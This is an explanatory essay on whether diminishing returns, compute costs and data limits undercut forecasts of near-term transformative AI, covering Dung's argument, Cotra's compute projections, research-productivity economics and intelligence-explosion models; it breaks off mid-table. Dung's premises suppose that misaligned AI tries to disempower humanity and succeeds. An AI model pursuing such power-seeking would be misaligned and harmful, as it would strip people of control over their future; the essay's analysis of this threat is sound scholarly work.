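# Diminishing returns and scaling limits as objections to near-term transformative AI

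## The claim that general AI will arrive within decades

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity usually rest on a forecast that people will be able to build sufficiently powerful AI by a stated date, such as 2035 or 2100. The main evidence for the forecast is how fast AI models have improved as developers made them larger and trained them with more computing power. Critics answer that such progress tends to slow down, because new ideas take more effort to find as a field matures, each further improvement in a model takes far more computing power than the last, the supply of training text is finite, and spending cannot keep multiplying. These are *slowdown objections*, and the forecast that critics dispute is the *arrival premise*.

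*General AI*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds humans in all or nearly all cognitive abilities. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it is fully general. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports on a 2022 tournament in which the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong record of predicting world events) gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 and transformative AI only 3.75%. The organisers' test for transformative AI was demanding, requiring a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak.

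*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. It has grown so much that people count it in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. *Pre-training* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. A *plateau* is a lasting stop, or near stop, in the growth of AI capabilities. If models improve at half the old pace, progress has slowed but has not reached a plateau.

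### Dung's argument

In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung published an unusually explicit version of the case for catastrophe. It has five premises:

1. By 2100, humanity can build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity can build such AI by then, someone will.
3. If people build it, at least some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its designers did not want.
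4. Some of that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true, and Dung invites readers to assign their own probability to each. The fifth premise is close to true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if its attempt would succeed. Premises two to four concern incentives, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and the usefulness of power for almost any goal. Slowdown objections dispute only the first premise.

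The premise could hold even if progress stalled somewhat short of general AI. Dung thinks that AI superior to humans in a few areas that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion, could be enough. Such systems would work quickly and without fatigue, and they would exist in large numbers, since a developer with the compute to train one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies.

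Dung uses "humanity can build" to mean that the AI would come into existence if states and companies put enough effort into building it and nobody put enough effort into stopping them. A shortage of electricity or chips that no amount of effort could overcome therefore counts against premise one, while a loss of interest among investors counts against premise two. Objections about cost often mix these two problems together.

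### The support for the first premise

Dung starts from the record of language models, whose scale consists of the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the amount of training data, and the compute. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as each of these grows, provided the other two aren't limiting it. Dung concedes that this regularity covers only text prediction and can't be used to predict which other abilities will appear. But performance on nearly every interesting test had also risen sharply with scale, and new abilities had appeared, such as learning a task from a handful of examples.

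From there Dung generalises. Nobody has identified an important ability that fails to improve with scale, so the best-supported hypothesis, in Dung's view, is that more scale will eventually produce general AI. (Dung adds that a levelling-off just short of human level would be quite a coincidence.)

This inductive argument leaves open how much an ability improves with scale, and the slowdown objections rely on that gap. An ability that improves a little with every tenfold increase in compute fits Dung's generalisation but could still take centuries to reach human level. Running a business is a good test case. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, discussed several experiments in which AI did this. In one, an AI managing a Stockholm café hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but also ordered 120 eggs with no means of cooking them. As of July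 2026, Wiblin judged that models had gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at such messy work. This was an improvement, as Dung would predict, but Wiblin could not tell whether performance on messy work was catching up with performance on tidy tasks, such as well-specified programming, because nobody had a measure that covered both.

So Dung also needs an estimate of how much further AI will scale. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, projected in a 2020 report how much compute developers would be able to afford for training their largest models. Dung takes from this report a figure of roughly ten orders of magnitude of growth between 2025 and 2100. Dung concludes that if scaling is enough for general AI, an increase that large should make general AI feasible before the century ends.

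Dung also argues that if scaling language models fails, another breakthrough might succeed, since more years remain until 2100 than have passed since the field began in 1956. This consideration is much vaguer, but it means that even proof that current methods will stall would lower the probability of premise one without bringing it to zero. Dung calls the whole case tentative and accepts that a disaster such as nuclear war could halt technological progress.

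### Where the ten orders of magnitude come from

Cotra's projection, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes it, multiplies two trends. The price of compute halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude, then levels off. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025 until it reaches 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. As Hadshar notes, Cotra started from a one-billion-dollar run in 2025 and assumed that this economy would grow at 3% a year. One per cent of American output would then be about $2.2 trillion in 2100, so spending would grow about 2,200-fold, or a little over three orders of magnitude. Together with the six from cheaper compute, this means the compute used in the largest training run would grow by between nine and ten orders of magnitude.

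The projection therefore already allows for a good deal of slowdown. Ten orders of magnitude over 75 years is an average growth of about 36% a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review of how the forecast had fared, training compute has recently been growing 3.6-fold a year, which would deliver all ten orders in eighteen years. Dung's figure doesn't depend on that pace lasting, so a critic would have to show that average growth to 2100 will fall well below 36%, not just that the current pace can't last. On Cotra's assumptions, the growth also comes early, with between five and six of the ten orders arriving by 2050.

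Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, and multiplying compute by these savings gives *effective compute*. Dung's ten orders of magnitude don't include these savings, and Cotra's forecast was furthest off on them. Astral Codex Ten found that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but far too low on algorithms, which made compute about three times as productive each year when Cotra had expected a gain of around 30%. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against an expected 3.6-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and had said that this part of the model got the least attention. Cotra (2020) also described the numbers as "very much in flux" in the post that announced the work, *Draft report on AI timelines*.

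Dung's argument gives little support for the claim that ten orders of magnitude would be enough, because it borrows Cotra's estimate of the compute that will be available but barely addresses how much general AI would need. Cotra estimated that requirement through several comparisons with biology, and said in an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI lists the central values, all assuming 2020 algorithms. If training a transformative model takes about as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32, the requirement is around 10^28 operations. Estimates that combine the brain's processing power with the data needs of neural networks run from 10^32 to 10^37, depending on how long a task must run before the model gets feedback on its performance. Repeating the computation of all evolution since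 the first neurons would take 10^41.

Cotra's starting point for 2025 was about 4 × 10^26 operations, so ten more orders of magnitude would bring the total to a few times 10^36. That is well above most of the estimates, but slightly below the highest neural network estimate and more than four orders of magnitude below the evolution estimate. Algorithmic savings would close some of the remaining gap. Cotra's model, which weighted the estimates by plausibility and included these savings, gave a 78% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2100.

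The reliability of that percentage is disputed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply to the Astral Codex Ten review, argues that the compute requirement is the hard part of any such forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The first point seems right, because growth in compute can be checked against public records, while the requirement will remain a guess until somebody builds general AI. For Dung's argument, this means only that an increase of ten orders of magnitude, though very large, would be enough on many reasonable guesses but not all.

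### Three claims that critics run together

"General AI is coming" can mean at least three things:

- **The possibility claim**: humanity will be able to build general AI by 2100.
- **The ten-year claim**: general AI will arrive within about ten years.
- **The explosion claim**: the arrival of general AI will set off an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback process in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate.

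Dung defends the possibility claim and says that the argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Cotra's original median date for transformative AI was 2050, so in 2020 someone could accept the possibility claim and still doubt the ten-year claim.

Since then the ten-year claim has become central to the debate. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Wiblin thinks it plausible that AI could fully take over AI research and development in 2028, but also sees a real chance of a slower course lasting until the mid-2030s, which is still within about ten years.

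Careful forecasters treat the explosion claim as a separate question. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, separately predicts when AI will be good enough that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, and how quickly AI would go on from there to outperform top experts at virtually everything. In mid-2026 the forecasters changed their model to include the time it takes to retrain an AI after each improvement in its software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, while the expected arrival dates moved slightly earlier. Wiblin describes a similar possibility in which AI takes over AI research but progress only doubles in speed because everyone is still waiting for compute.

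Keeping the claims apart matters because one slowdown can refute the ten-year claim and hardly affect the possibility claim. The 2022 tournament offers a worked example. Its superforecasters expected compute prices to halve every 4.1 years, where Cotra had said 2.5, and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. With those figures in Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI slips from 2050 to about 2090. Forty years is a huge delay, and anyone preparing for general AI in the 2030s would want to know about it. But the model still gives around a 60% chance that the necessary compute will be affordable by 2100. (The superforecasters themselves were much more sceptical than this and probably would not have accepted the model. Their forecast for the cost of the largest training run by 2024, $35 million, was already too low in 2023.)

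### Objections about rate and objections about kind

The cognitive scientists Gary Marcus and Brenden Lake have argued that current types of neural networks lack an ingredient of intelligence that no amount of scaling will supply. Candidates include causal models of the world, the ability to build complex thoughts from simpler parts, and the ability to learn from little data. Dung replies that current models already show versions of most of these abilities, and that critics should specify which ability is missing and why more scale would not produce it.

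Marcus and Lake object that the method is wrong. A slowdown objection is that the method works, but its gains will come too slowly or cost too much to reach general AI by the stated date. If developers had unlimited compute, data, money and research staff, the slowdown objection would no longer apply, but Marcus and Lake's would.

Objections about kind and objections about rate are not always easy to separate. Among Wiblin's reasons for thinking that general AI could still be a long way off, one is about kind (models may lack some crucial ability that current methods can hardly train) and one is about rate (a shortage of compute may hold research back). Another falls in between. Developers now rely heavily on *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. It works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody outside the companies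 knows how far the resulting skills carry over to work that is harder to check. Learning from little data is also a borderline case, because a model's need for far more examples than a person becomes a serious problem only when examples run out.

This section covers only objections about the rate of progress. Participants in the 2022 tournament raised several of these, arguing that chip prices had been falling more slowly since 2010, that spending could not keep rising at its current pace for many more years, that a shortage of data would hold back language models, and that very high rates of algorithmic improvement rarely last. Other participants answered that more valuable AI would attract more money, and that scarce compute would push researchers to use it more efficiently. The table lists the main slowdown objections, the resource each one concerns, and the claims it challenges.

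| Slowdown objection | Input in short supply | Claim under threat |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas get harder to find | Research effort | Explosion claim; also the ten-year claim if algorithmic progress slows soon |
| Each gain in capability takes far more compute | Compute | Ten-year claim; also the possibility claim if ten more orders of magnitude are too few |
| Training text is finite | Data | Ten-year claim |
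| Costs cannot keep multiplying | Money, chips and electricity | Ten-year claim; also the possibility claim if growth ends far below Cotra's projection |
| Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have limits of their own | Checkable tasks, and compute for each answer | Ten-year claim |
| AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments | Compute for experiments | Explosion claim |

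## Why new ideas cost more research over time

The idea that discoveries take more research as a field matures comes from economics. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, illustrates it with a person fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. At first a catch takes minutes, because the fish near the surface are easy to fool. The remaining fish are shrewder and live deeper, so a catch takes hours, then days, then weeks. Similarly, researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that research can get easier for a while in a young field, but thinks nearly every field gets harder beyond some point. Handing the research to AI would not prevent this, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

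### Chips, crops and medicines

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how quickly the research needed for new ideas grows. They define *research productivity* as a technology's yearly percentage improvement divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The effective number is research spending divided by the typical wage of a highly educated worker, so money spent on equipment counts as if it had paid for researchers. If 100 researchers once improved a product by 10% a year and the same improvement now takes 200, research productivity has halved.

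Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year. The effective number of researchers rose eighteenfold while that rate held steady, so research productivity fell eighteenfold. The fall is eightfold under a narrow definition of whose research counts and 26-fold under a broad one.

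Crop yields in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed grew 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, but yields grew more slowly at the end of that period than at the start, and research productivity fell by a factor of 52. When Bloom and colleagues also count research on pests and weeds, research productivity falls by a factor of 12 for corn and rises slightly for cotton.

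For medicines, Bloom and colleagues count the new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. By this measure, research productivity in 2007 was an eleventh of its 1970 level, and by 2014 it had recovered to a fifth. Scannell and colleagues, whose 2012 study Thorstad cites, found a steeper drop over a longer period. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Drug counts are a crude measure, since a minor drug counts as much as a major one, and stricter trials can raise costs even if good ideas are plentiful. So Bloom and colleagues also measured years of life saved per published cancer trial. That figure rose until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply, which fits Thorstad's point about young fields.

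Research effort across the American economy has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity has not grown any faster. Research productivity has halved about every 13 years. According to the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund later found the same pattern outside the United States.

Some dispute measuring research output by percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had doubled in density about 25 times since the early 1970s, making them some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would therefore add 32 million times as many transistors as the first, so it is not surprising that it would take 25 times as many researchers. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For AI, though, percentage growth seems the right measure, because each comparable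 gain in ability has tended to require multiplying effective compute, not adding a fixed amount to it.

A more serious problem is that the figures for the whole economy are weak evidence that research drives growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed them in *Estimating Idea Production* and could not rule out that research, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, had no effect on productivity. Research and productivity both rose so smoothly that the effect of more research is nearly impossible to separate from the effect of harder problems. Someone who already believes that research drives growth can still use the figures to estimate how much harder research has become.

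### The growth law

Economists usually describe the process with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, R is the research input, and θ (theta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more people work on a problem at once. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

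If R stays constant, the formula implies that A^β rises by the same amount every year. Each doubling of A multiplies A^β by 2^β, so the rise in A^β needed for each doubling is 2^β times the previous one and takes 2^β times as long. With β = 1, if the first doubling takes one year, the next three take two, four and eight years, and the tenth takes 512.

Chips are a much milder case. Assuming λ = 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 0.2, so with constant research each doubling would take only 15% longer than the last. These increases compound, so if the industry had kept its research at the 1971 level, the progress it made by 2014 would have taken around 250 years instead of 43, and the next doubling would have taken nearly 40 years instead of two.

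Suppose R grows at a steady rate. For A to grow steadily too, the right-hand side of the formula must stay constant, so R^λ must grow as fast as A^β. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times that of R. The ratio λ/β is the *returns parameter*, r. It is also the number of times A doubles each time cumulative research doubles, because under steady growth cumulative research grows at the same rate as yearly research.

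For chips, r is 1/0.2, or 5. Research grew at about 7% a year, and five times 7% gives the 35% annual growth in chip density. If research had grown at only 3.5% a year, density growth would eventually have settled at 17.5% a year, and density would have doubled about every four years.

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips have the lowest β of any technology that Bloom and colleagues studied. It fell so fast because the industry expanded its research very quickly and used up easy ideas sooner. A steep fall in research productivity can therefore reflect heavy investment in a field where ideas are still fairly easy to find.

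### How fast AI software improves

For AI software, A is the efficiency of training, so doubling it halves the compute needed to reach a given performance. Researchers estimate its growth by comparing older and newer models of equal ability, or by fitting a formula that relates ability to compute and release date. Data for both methods is scarce because companies often keep their compute secret and most tests become too easy within a few years.

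The estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), direct comparisons between models give figures from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the researchers call the method "quite unreliable". *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's 2026 survey of the evidence, lists estimates for pre-training from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess for all training is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, but he warns that this guess may be partly arbitrary.

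Even where estimates agree, they may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three well-known estimates that compute needs halve every six to eight months. Two are for training a model, and the third is for running one. Running costs have fallen largely because developers train small models to imitate large ones, a technique called distillation, which is different from finding a better way to train the large ones.

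It is also unclear how many new ideas the measured progress reflects. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that algorithmic progress made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations responsible. They took a small modern model, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Including published estimates for other improvements raised the total, but it remained below a factor of 100.

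Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of various sizes with two designs, the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a better one. By extending this trend to the compute of notable models in 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers had cut the compute needed 352-fold. Developers also learned to increase the amount of training data as fast as the size of the model, which cut it a further 3.7-fold. All the other changes they could account for cut it only 2.6-fold. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

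If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was a couple of discoveries that became more valuable as developers bought more compute. To show how the usual measure can mislead, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger models that all use the same modern design, so nothing new is invented from one model to the next. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs still grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers doesn't grow at all.

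However, this extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the trend has to hold across roughly five further orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more than model design. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a 2026 experiment that separated improvements in models since GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from improvements in the text used to train them. Early datasets consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were training separate programs to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. On a simple reading of the result, which the experimenters call naive, better data accounts for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

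### Returns to AI research

To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast the research input grew and how fast the software improved. Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, a free chess program. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength into gains in efficiency and used the number of test runs per day as the research input. For other kinds of software, they had only one figure for the overall rate of progress and used the number of people publishing on the subject as the input. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI research.

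| Technology | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn seed | 0.14 | Not given | From β in Bloom and colleagues |
| Chess software | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming (an optimisation method) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | Erdil and colleagues |
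| Three AI subfields | 1.2 to 1.9 | "Substantial" | Ho and Whitfill, in Chan and colleagues |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer chips | 5 | Not given | From β in Bloom and colleagues |

The ranges from Erdil and colleagues are 90% intervals. At their central estimate for computer vision, doubling research would eventually make the software about 2.7 times as efficient. AI software therefore seems to have better returns than corn breeding and worse returns than chip-making. If AI does the research, progress would increase R, so it matters a great deal whether r is above or below 1. While people do the research, any positive r allows steady progress as long as R keeps growing.

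None of these figures for AI is very reliable. Even with good data, an estimate can depend heavily on the method. For chess, simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. Good data is rare enough that *GATE* (2025), a model for forecasting AI automation, loosely bases its figure for returns to software research on the chess result.

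Estimates of r could be too low or too high. Some assume that AI software improves threefold a year, which Epoch AI considers too low. If the true rate is tenfold, dividing the growth rate of software by that of research input would give an r about twice as high. But measuring research input by counting authors leaves out the compute used for experiments and the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data. If those inputs have grown faster than the number of authors, the true r is lower than the estimates. Gundlach and colleagues' work also suggests a lower r, because it attributes some gains to growth in compute that the usual method attributes to research.

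### Steady progress with rising inputs

Progress can continue at the same pace while research productivity falls, if research inputs grow fast enough. Chips improved at a steady pace for four decades while the industry's research productivity fell eighteenfold, because firms kept spending more on research. Bloom and colleagues call this a "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A critic who uses falling productivity to argue against the arrival premise must also show that research inputs will stop growing, or grow much more slowly, before the stated date.

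According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has so far increased about fivefold a year, and would be some 3,000 times higher by 2030 if that continued. Limits on spending may well end this growth, but that is a separate argument and needs its own evidence.

AI software would improve much more slowly if research inputs stopped growing. Computer vision software doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, it would become 10,000 times as efficient over ten years. If research input instead stayed constant and β were close to 1, the central estimate of Erdil and colleagues, the gain over ten years would be only about tenfold. Across their 90% interval for β, the gain ranges from 2.5-fold to 150-fold. Efficiency would not plateau in any of these cases, because under the growth law a constant research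 input always produces some improvement.

The possibility claim is harder to undermine in this way. Slower software progress would not reduce Dung's ten orders of magnitude, but the six that come from cheaper compute depend on chip research. If the price of compute follows the same law as chip density, with r = 5, making compute a million times cheaper would require yearly research to grow about sixteenfold. Over the fifty years that Cotra's price trend implies, that is less than 6% a year, slightly slower than the industry's research grew from 1971 to 2014. Physical limits on chips could still stop the trend earlier. Thorstad also concedes that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, but thinks it does threaten the many orders of magnitude of improvement that an intelligence explosion would require.

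A critic of the ten-year claim may need less evidence than it first appears, because compute and software progress are linked. If most efficiency gains come from innovations that help mainly at large scale, a halt in the growth of compute would slow software progress too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that improvements that don't depend on scale raised efficiency 2.6-fold over eleven years, or about 9% a year. They add that without a lot of compute, researchers might not recognise an innovation as important as the transformer, since its advantage could be slight or absent in small experiments.

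Better training data weakens the link between compute growth and software progress. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the year before its survey without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more plausible explanation than scale-dependent innovations. If compute stopped growing, software progress would probably slow a good deal, but not to as little as 9% a year.

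## The growth-rate argument against an intelligence explosion

While people do the research, progress slows unless more researchers are hired. If AI systems did the research, each improvement in AI would also increase the research effort, and progress might speed up by itself. The statistician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

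The *singularity hypothesis* is the claim that an intelligence explosion will continue until machines far surpass humans, causing a sharp break in human history. Most earlier critics argued that the idea of "general intelligence" was too unclear, or that machines would not reach the human level any time soon. Thorstad instead disputes that intelligence would grow as fast as the hypothesis requires.

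### How Chalmers and Bostrom argued for an explosion

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with explicit premises. It distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence: "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that AI will exist, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will come soon after that, unless something like a war or a decision to stop prevents it. Chalmers cautiously allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step.

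The argument for an intelligence explosion relies on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent machines rises in proportion. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 73rd successor is more than a thousand times as intelligent as the first machine. But if each percentage gain is only nine-tenths of the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), intelligence never reaches three times its starting level.

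The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used an equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the quality-weighted design effort put into improving a system. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose an AI improves itself with optimization power proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that doubling the AI's intelligence halves the effort needed for the next unit, growth is *hyperbolic*. The percentage rate rises along with I, and the formula gives an infinite value at a finite date.

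Bostrom's example assumes falling recalcitrance. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit a system whose human developers keep contributing a fixed amount of effort. The AI's contribution equals theirs at the start and then grows with its intelligence. Without the AI's help, the developers would have needed 18 months for a single doubling. With it, the second doubling takes less than five months and the third less than three.

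### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Ordinary exponential growth is usually too slow for the singularity hypothesis. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even a quantity that doubles every two years needs twenty. Hyperbolic growth is fast enough, but it tends not to last. Thorstad's example is a well-known 1960 model of world population, which extrapolated the accelerating growth of the time to an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Advocates of the hypothesis therefore have to show that growth will stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, not just that it is fast now.

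Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt this:

1. Sustained growth at such rates is implausible at the outset, so only very strong evidence could make it believable.
2. Good ideas get harder to find, and even a small fall in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.
3. A single bottleneck, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, can hold up the whole process.
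4. Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten atoms wide, the chips can overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and similar tasks.

To illustrate the last of these, Thorstad notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, a claim few people would accept. If each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

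Thorstad argues that these reasons put the burden of proof on advocates of an explosion, not that they make one impossible. Thorstad also softened the wording between the 2022 working paper, which called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", and the 2024 published article, which calls them "undersupported". An undersupported claim may still be true, so much depends on how good the advocates' arguments are.

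### The evidence for falling or constant difficulty

Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis in two sentences. He argued that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He also argued that among humans, a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person, had made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

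Thorstad objects that Turing is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. A skeptic can accept that returns were excellent in the 1940s and still expect them to fall later. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so more intelligence does not automatically bring more ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers could restate the proportionality thesis entirely in terms of design ability, but then the example would fail because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything. These objections seem right. They leave the thesis with almost no evidence, though they don't refute it.

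Bostrom gave more detailed reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. Three are realistic: engineers could streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain, train an AI on far more text, or run it on more and better hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements could come quickly, but sees no reason to think they would go far enough to produce an intelligence explosion. Humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress, for example, and that knowledge "has only taken us so far". Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough, or that AI might pass a threshold of general reasoning and then rapidly improve itself. Thorstad thinks these two suggestions restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

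Bostrom inferred that recalcitrance falls as 1/I from the history of computing, supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. The inference would be sound if effort had been constant, because yearly gains could then keep growing only if each unit of capacity became easier to add. But chip research grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and computing capacity is not the same as intelligence. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's equation would therefore not give even exponential growth.

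For hardware, that conclusion is mistaken. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit, but the eighteenfold increase is in the effort needed for one more doubling. Chip density doubled about every two years, so a year's progress added about three million times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971. Since effort rose only eighteenfold, the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Recalcitrance fell roughly as 1/I^0.8, which is a little slower than 1/I but still fast enough for hyperbolic growth in Bostrom's equation.

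Thorstad's reply to Bostrom therefore depends on intelligence lagging behind hardware. If each doubling of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence did rise eighteenfold, and Thorstad is right. But whether each doubling adds the same amount depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, which gives the odds that one player will beat another, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, so Thorstad can reasonably ask advocates what "a thousand times more intelligent" means, but the lack of a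 scale also weakens the claim that intelligence has grown only linearly.

### Putting AI labour into the growth law

One way round this problem is to measure efficiency instead of intelligence. In the growth law, A can stand for the efficiency of AI software and R for research input. Suppose that AI systems do all the research. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much AI work, so R equals A multiplied by C, the amount of compute available for running them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concentrates on this kind of feedback because it could operate even without better chips. Replacing R with C × A gives:

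growth rate of A = θ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If C stays constant, the outcome depends on the returns parameter r = λ/β. If r is above 1, growth accelerates as A rises. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero, although A never stops rising.

Each doubling of efficiency makes the next doubling harder, but it also doubles the AI workforce. With λ = 1 and the central estimate for computer vision, r = 1.4, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much research as the last, but the doubled workforce completes it in about 0.8 times as long. With the estimate for chess software, r = 0.83, each doubling takes 2.3 times as much research, so it takes longer than the last even with twice the workforce. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes one year.

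| Returns parameter, r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time taken by the tenth doubling | Total time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess software) | 2.3 times | 3.6 years | 21 years |
| 1 (break-even) | 2 times | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.4 (computer vision) | 1.6 times | 2 months | 4.8 years |

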